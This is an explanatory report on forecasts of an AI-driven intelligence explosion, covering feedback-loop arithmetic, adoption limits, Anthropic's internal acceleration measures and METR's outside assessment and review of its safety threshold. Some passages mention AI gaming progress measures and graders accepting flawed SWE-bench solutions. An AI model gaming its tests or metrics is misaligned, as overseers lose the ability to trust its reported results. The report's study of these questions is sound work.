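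Arrival dates are still useful. If human researchers were going to reach AGI within two years by scaling up current methods, AI's contribution could shift the date only slightly, so the date would be close to an independent input. A date from a model that includes the feedback can also summarize that model. But it is a mistake to treat an arrival date as the start of the acceleration.

A forecaster's median date can also hide a substantial chance of a much earlier intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But in a debate with Kokotajlo, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Comparing only their median dates would overstate how much they disagree about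 the next two years.

Automated research doesn't have a clear starting date either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) argues that automation probably won't happen as one recognisable event, is in some sense already happening, and will take place almost entirely out of public view. "Trigger" is therefore slightly misleading, because the process is more like k rising gradually as AI takes over more of the work.

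### Would a superhuman AI researcher already be an AGI?

The main objection to this view is that research requires a broad range of skills. Someone who leads a research project decides which problems are worth working on, divides up scarce computing power, notices when an impressive result is an error, and changes the plan over months as evidence comes in. An AI that outperformed every human at all of this could probably do most other intellectual work too. If so, a superhuman AI researcher would effectively be an AGI, and distinguishing between the two would hardly change a forecast.

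Anthropic considers a related objection, that humans still do the work that matters most. It reports that Claude, its AI model, matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals. Anthropic replies, as Clark does, that AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale up part of a working system, fix what breaks and repeat. Much of that is engineering, which AI already does well.

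Some evidence also suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with what the human had done. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human had chosen badly, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise is more informative than the level, but choosing the next step in a session is very different from choosing a research programme.

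Humans could also keep the part of the work that needs judgement. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and AI does the other 95% without taking up any human time, each researcher can direct twenty times as many projects, even if AI's judgement doesn't improve. But the projects would compete for the same chips, and a better AI couldn't raise the number beyond twenty times unless humans gave up some of the remaining 5%.

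How much the objection matters may depend on which kind of judgement is slow to improve. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste in two. One part is knowing which small-scale results will hold up at large scale, which AI can practise because labs find out each time they scale something up. The other part is knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to measure. If both improve at the same fast rate, AI surpasses top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, this happens in February 2029. The rates are assumptions, so the twenty-month difference isn't evidence that judgement will be slow to improve, but it does show that an explosion could still happen within a few years if it is.

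The objection is probably right about the end of the process, since replacing the last human researchers may well take abilities so general that AGI would arrive at about the same time. It is much less convincing about the beginning, because research can accelerate a great deal while people still supply the judgement. An AGI date could therefore be a reasonable estimate of when human researchers are no longer needed, but tell us little about when the acceleration starts.

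### More efficient, or more intelligent?

Even full automation of AI research might not lead to AGI quickly. Ord points out that many recent models of an intelligence explosion don't model intelligence. They start with AI that can do research as well as a human and track how efficiently it uses computing power, which avoids the difficult problem of measuring intelligence. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more capable than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".

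He still considers such models useful as a rough lower bound. The AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably involves both. But a lower bound on overall progress doesn't show how far any particular ability will rise. For example, having a thousand times as many machine-learning researchers doesn't necessarily mean that any of them can run a company.

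Patel argues that general ability will follow because past methods have spread beyond their original uses. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. The researcher Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure of progress that AI can't game is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cites his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In it, better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers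 can work on without expertise in other fields.

That is reasonable evidence that better research methods improve many abilities at once, but not that they improve all of them. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run AI on large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

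Reed goes further and argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Code is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most jobs the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step, so learning more efficiently from the available data wouldn't help. Automated researchers might not notice the problem, because their test scores could keep rising. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs. He concludes that AI will get the practice it needs for most other work only when companies deploy it throughout the economy, which can't happen as fast as computation in a data centre.

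## The view that physical limits and slow adoption set the pace

Most people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is close think AI is still improving, but they make one or both of two claims. The first is that AI will speed up AI research without causing runaway progress. The second is that even runaway progress inside a lab would reach the rest of the world slowly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates the forecast that AI will soon improve itself from the forecasts that superintelligence is imminent and that the world will soon be transformed. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2030 and still think that hospitals, courts and building sites will take decades to change.

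### Faster research without a runaway

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he doubts whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, though he adds that he could be wrong and that better data is needed.

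In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, Naam's estimate roughly corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2, if the loop sustains itself at k = 1 and its strength scales in the same way. One unit of progress made by other means would lead to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which would lead to still less, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k), or between 1.11 and 1.25 units. The feedback would therefore add at most a quarter to the original progress.

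The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarises the case behind the estimate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). By Smith's account, Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability yields a smaller speed-up than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, but METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, mostly because of AI. The acceleration is compatible with Naam's main claim, because even a weak loop speeds research up, though it doesn't keep speeding it up. A harder problem for Naam is that his estimate comes from current data, and the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, unless ideas become so much harder to find that this cancels the gain.

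Lambert makes a different argument, based on how labs build models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that a runaway requires each round of self-improvement to bring a bigger gain than the last, with no friction reducing the gains. He expects plenty of friction, and thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Some of the friction comes from optimizing narrow measures. AI agents can already lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text it hasn't seen) by trying small changes one at a time. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together instead of improving one number. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, which was supposed to automate model design,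 caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

In his reply to Cindy Wu, Patel says that the loss on unseen text is more than a proxy for progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because lowering that loss is the purpose of pretraining. A computer can also check the result. Patel's argument is stronger than Lambert's for pretraining but weaker for post-training, where no single score captures what users want.

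Lambert's other main worry is that a lab won't be able to use all its agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, he writes, but few people can get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to hit the same problem. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

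1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose 90% of a research project can be divided among agents working in parallel. Four agents make it 3.1 times faster, 40 make it 8.2 times faster and 400 make it 9.8 times faster. No number of agents could make it more than ten times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

Faster AI could raise that ceiling. Smith quotes Patel's point that today's AI already works at about ten times human speed. If AI also did the indivisible tenth of the project ten times as fast, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100. Faster AI wouldn't help if the indivisible part is waiting for a training run or a human decision.

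Lambert also thinks humans will keep control of who gets computing power, a lasting but fairly small source of friction in his view. By September, in *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) also questioned whether labs can keep spending a constant share of their growing compute on internal research while they prepare to go public. They might if the research pays for itself, for example by producing an agent that halves the cost of serving customers and so frees a great deal of compute.

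In the same essay, Lambert reports forecasts that the AI researchers Charlie O'Neill, Beren Millidge and John Schulman gave on Patel's podcast. He had an AI model summarise their answers, so the details are a little less certain.

| Time until AI can… | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a remote worker's job for a month | 1 year, or 2 if it must work through a browser | About 3 years; 80–90% of the work sooner | About 1 year, for an "okay" version |
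| Make AI researchers ten times as productive | 5–10 years | No estimate of his own, but finds 2 years plausible | About 2 years |
| Surpass top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years | About 5 years in the areas labs focus on | 3–4 years |

Many people would call the remote worker AGI. O'Neill and Schulman nearly agree on when it will arrive, but O'Neill expects it to take several more years after that for research to go ten times faster, while Schulman expects about one. O'Neill thinks the bottleneck will be absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. Lambert leans the same way. He believes that designing and testing experiments will soon go ten times faster, but that forming hypotheses and building intuition won't, because people's understanding will improve only a little. He says a foundational breakthrough by AI that took imagination would change his mind.

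Lambert's position still implies a decade of very fast change. He quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years but thinks things will move so quickly that the people who predicted it will seem to have been right.

### Slow change even if AI improves fast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that the outside world sets the pace of AI's effects. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which they consider both normal and important. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a lab develops it, and that many steps separate development from deployment. They therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. When readers warmed to the essay because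 GPT-5 had disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that those readers had probably misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have made anyone more sceptical of the essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply a version of this claim to labs. They don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because AI can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems by improving its own design. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, where superintelligence emerges in a fairly isolated lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI advances through rough feedback between research and real use. If they are right, slow adoption would also slow down the labs. This is close to Reed's argument that AI needs practice in most jobs before it can do them well.

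Narayanan and Kapoor's remark in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement looks much weaker now, but their economic argument doesn't depend on it. The evidence for that argument comes mostly from earlier technologies and earlier forms of AI. Prospect magazine reports two of their examples: hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. They also point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

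The sepsis predictors and the cars were delayed partly because the technology wasn't good enough, which better AI could fix. Air traffic control is slow to change for institutional reasons. Even if an AI designed a perfect replacement, people would still have to approve, buy and install it. The more that delays come from institutions, the less a forecaster can expect an intelligence explosion to shorten them.

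### The stages between a lab and the economy

In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from lab to society into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Forecasts of rapid growth also have to consider two further stages, in which changes in how people work lead to new technology and then to physical production.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
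|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model | Research and computing power |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Reliability, and the last stretch of work that makes a capability usable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | A firm reorganises its work around AI | Management, laws and habits |
| New technology | A new drug or battery | Experiments, trials and equipment |
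| Physical production | Factories and robots that make more of both | Construction, materials, permits and the supply of robots |

Firms can pass through the product stage quickly when the only obstacle is inconvenience. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. OpenAI then made ChatGPT switch to them automatically, and their use rose sharply. Adaptation is usually much slower. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised production around them, which took decades.

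Whether AI will repeat that history depends partly on how much firms must change to use it. Factories had to change their layout to suit electric motors, but an AI that could learn a job by reading the manual and asking colleagues would fit into an existing firm much as a new employee does. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. It applies less where the obstacle is trust or legal responsibility. A hospital might refuse to let an excellent AI prescribe drugs if it was unclear who would be responsible for its mistakes.

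Rules can also slow work that everyone wants to speed up. In late 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster research would not have shortened that notice period.

Physical work also causes delays. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer known as geohot, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, describes suppliers sending the wrong part, a component failing after twenty minutes, and a chip warping in the oven. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, however clever the customer is. But a delay is different from a limit on growth. A factory that takes three months to make the first chip of a new design can still turn out chips every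 day after that. The delay slows progress more when engineers have to see each result before they can plan the next attempt, because they then get only four attempts a year.

### Technology explosions and industrial explosions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish two developments that might follow an intelligence explosion. A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the speed of technological progress across society. An industrial explosion is a rapid and sustained rise in how fast physical industry expands. They expect AI to produce both, and they treat physical limits more carefully than most people who share their conclusion do.

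They ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In their model,

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ to 0.75, to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β to 2.4, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In the long run, technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Effort has been growing at about 4% a year, which gives 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25%.

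Making progress ten times faster immediately requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Holding that pace for ten years then requires effort to grow by 40% a year, for a total increase of about 620 times (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has no software feedback loop and no growth in training compute, but research effort by AI still grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, which is about a ten-millionfold increase over a decade.

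Thinking is only part of research, so another version of the calculation splits research effort into 70% thinking and 30% physical labour and equipment, and holds the physical part fixed. The jump then has to be 3.7 times larger, and growth afterwards has to be about 57% a year. Together these multiply to an increase of about 7,400 times, still far below ten million.

The form of the equation matters more than the exact numbers. In this one, extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher version, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort because almost everything has to wait for experiments that can't run at the same time. In that version, multiplying effort by ten million raises growth about thirteenfold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding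 ideas, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once they include it.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiment, and could often replace experiments with simulations or reuse old data. They add that a few slow fields needn't hold down the average. Even if medicine stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. That is a fair point, but it makes the average a poor guide to when patients would get new treatments.

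An industrial explosion needs machines that can replace human physical labor. In the past, more machines always needed more people to run them, which limited growth. If robots could mine the materials, assemble other robots and build factories and power plants, industry could keep doubling without more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual time to build a power plant or high-tech factory at one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. In their toy example, a set of automated factories can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories work on making copies. The stock therefore grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

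Robots are a long way from that. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. In the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. The number of robots may be a bigger obstacle than their skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that manufacturers make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If costs fall as they did for solar panels, by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles, a 100,000-fold increase in that total (almost 17 doublings) would make robots roughly 97.5% cheaper. If yearly production doubled every year from 2025, it would reach a billion robots in about 2042.

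Many people expect competition to eliminate such delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if even one country let its factories expand as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that people too readily dismiss the obstacles to deployment by citing "competitive pressures". Competition could plausibly remove a permit requirement, but it is much less likely to remove the months it takes to build a factory, or to produce the first million robots before anyone has a factory to make them in.

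### What the adoption figures show

Many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, repeats these figures. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5%.

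These figures are more than two years old and predate AI agents that could do long tasks on their own. They are good evidence that AI use can be both widespread and shallow. They are little help in predicting how fast firms would adopt AI that could do an entire job, because no such AI was for sale then.

The same problem affects more recent impressions. A reader called Jim asked Patel whether he had a real job where he used AI every day. Jim did, and he wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and that well-specified coding tasks are a small part of that. He has argued for a year and a half that AI is less productive than it could be because it can't learn on the job. But his forecast only requires AI to be good at AI research at first.

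Patel and the sceptics both expect AI to have a modest effect on most workplaces now, so observing that effect doesn't favour either side. Weak productivity growth could mean that firms are slow to adopt AI that works, or that AI can't yet do the work. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where AI can clearly do a job well. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for evaluating AI agents into a warning system that detects when agents reach that point in different fields. The time from then until firms make real use of the agents would be a direct measure of diffusion.

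AI companies are one such case. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Adoption can evidently be very fast when the users work for the company that builds the product, because they understand it, can fix it, and don't need a regulator's permission. Hospitals have none of these advantages, so OpenAI's experience is almost useless for predicting adoption in medicine, though it is useful for predicting adoption in AI research.

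### When a forecast needs diffusion

A forecast of what AI will be able to do inside the labs can mostly ignore diffusion. To tell whether years of AI progress have happened in months, Chan and colleagues don't need to know whether anyone outside the company has used the result.

Slow adoption could hold back research mainly by limiting the labs' revenue. Lambert describes a precarious cycle in which labs raise capital, turn new computing power into revenue, and repeat the process while spending enormous sums on research. If a lab's compute bill triples every year but slow adoption means its revenue only doubles, after three years the bill is 27 times larger and the revenue 8 times larger. Investors have to cover the difference, or the lab has to slow down. Investors who expect superintelligence might pay for years, so slow adoption could take a long time to affect research. It matters even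 less if the explosion is short, because a company that needs only nine months of computing power can probably afford it even if its customers adopt AI slowly.

A forecast of economic growth has to model every stage, and the later stages can matter more than the date of superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and the first self-copying factories make up 1% of the world's industry in 2033. If they double every two and a half years, they match today's entire industry in about 2050. If nothing else changes, getting superintelligence a year earlier brings that date forward by a year, while cutting the doubling time to one year brings it forward to about 2040.

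Many social effects of AI can occur before new factories are built, but they are harder to predict than either capabilities or output. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote in 2025. They also cite Kokotajlo's year-by-year forecast from 2021, *What 2026 looks like*. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

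## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most people on both sides of the debate about an intelligence explosion agree that AI already speeds up AI research, but they disagree about how much. In 2026 Anthropic publicly put its own speed-up at less than 2 times, while its staff put theirs at about 12 times. The two figures measure different things, so both could be roughly right.

### Automation, productivity and pace

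The share of work automated is the fraction of research work that AI does. The productivity gain, which forecasters often call labour uplift, is how much AI increases what researchers achieve. The pace of progress is how fast AI models improve compared with some earlier period.

Suppose a project used to take a team 100 days, and AI now does 90% of the work, which took people 90 days. People still need 10 days for the rest. If AI does its share instantly, the project takes 10 days and the team is ten times as productive, the most that Amdahl's law allows. If AI does its share only twice as fast as people did, the project takes 55 days and the team is 1.8 times as productive.

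The pace of progress rises less than researchers' productivity, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. A common simplification is that, with computing power fixed, the pace is proportional to the square root of effective labour. A team that became ten times as productive would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Progress 1.7 times as fast would require about 2.9 times (1.7²) the effective labour.

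In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also accounts for the gains in AI capabilities that come from training models with more computing power, which better research methods don't speed up. If software and computing power used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace without companies buying chips any faster. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times, and squaring this gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

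### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

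The result hardly changes if coding is more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes. If AI makes coding 23 times as fast, so that researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, the uplift is 2.75. If AI makes coding only 4.2 times as fast and researchers now code almost all the time, the uplift is 3.07. Kwa can also rule out the extreme case in which extra code is useless without a matching increase in other work, because code output could then have only doubled, however fast AI wrote it.

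Lines of code are a weak measure of output, because developers may write wordier code with AI. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift of about 2. Some of the new code may also be of little value. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5.

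Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely.

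People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but the developers' error of about 40 percentage points is still a reason to be cautious about polls that rely on such estimates.

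METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would have understated the gain. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's conversations with participants suggested that AI was helping more than it had a year earlier, but the experiment provided only very weak evidence of how much more.

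In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another graded how much of it AI did, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

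Human grading would be better, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only a grading error. The resulting productivity gain is harder to estimate. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive. But Claude also works alongside people on most of the rest, so the true gain could be much larger. Patel reported rising use of coding agents at OpenAI, but this is even less informative because it measures what researchers spend on AI, not what they get from it.

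METR had already criticised how Anthropic used such evidence in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly for forecasting, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence, including its own tests.

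### METR's assessment

Anthropic later gave METR much more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far of how fast an AI company is progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

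The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

| Measurement | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
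| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have been surprising |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed can move the estimate almost anywhere between 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, and 2.9x. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

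METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

METR had other evidence for its overall judgement, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not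 have settled the question.

METR had reasons to be both tough and lenient. It controlled its own conclusions, but it disclosed that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Unreleased models provide the most valuable public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump in April, when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

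The jump may have had a cause other than AI speeding up research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than its usual trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again once compute returned to that trend. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the overall acceleration.

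### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined the doubled pace with the 80% share and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed, its contribution is:

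1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

If the causes multiply instead of adding, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, for a total of 2x. Starting from the index's 1.9x instead of 2x, AI's factor is 1.72 if the causes add and 1.67 if they multiply.

The range of plausible answers is much wider. If AI's share stays at 80%, the multiplying method gives an AI contribution of 1.2x for a total pace of 1.3x, and 2.4x for a total pace of 3x. If the total pace is 2x but AI's share is only half, its contribution is 1.4x. Even so, the central estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November at under 4%.

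A 1.7x pace requires more than 1.7 times the effective labour. Under the square-root rule alone, it takes 2.9 times as much. If half of past progress came from growing computing power, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to reach that pace, which takes 5.8 times the labour.

Cotra argues that the true uplift at Anthropic must be higher still, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After months at double the old pace, researchers need more help than they did at the start to maintain that pace. She estimates an uplift of about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but the agreement is weak support for either number. The 12x comes from informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, and Cotra's 10x depends heavily on the square-root rule.

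The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has a rival explanation that requires no contribution from AI. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from training reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems at length, a year after OpenAI did. In a comment posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

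This is a strong objection, because it explains why each company sped up once by about the same amount. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. For METR's 80% to be right too, those factors must have faded while AI's help grew, leaving the total pace at about 2x. That could have happened if gains from the new training methods came quickly and then ran out, but the evidence that might confirm this is redacted. If a single change in training methods caused the speedup, future progress should follow a steeper but fairly straight trend, whereas help from steadily improving AI should keep bending the trend upwards unless research gets harder just as fast.

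In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. Brinsa describes a private version of the August report in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2x and the company thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

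The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. By Cotra's account, the company crosses it when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, concludes only that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It accepts that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

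### What outsiders can measure

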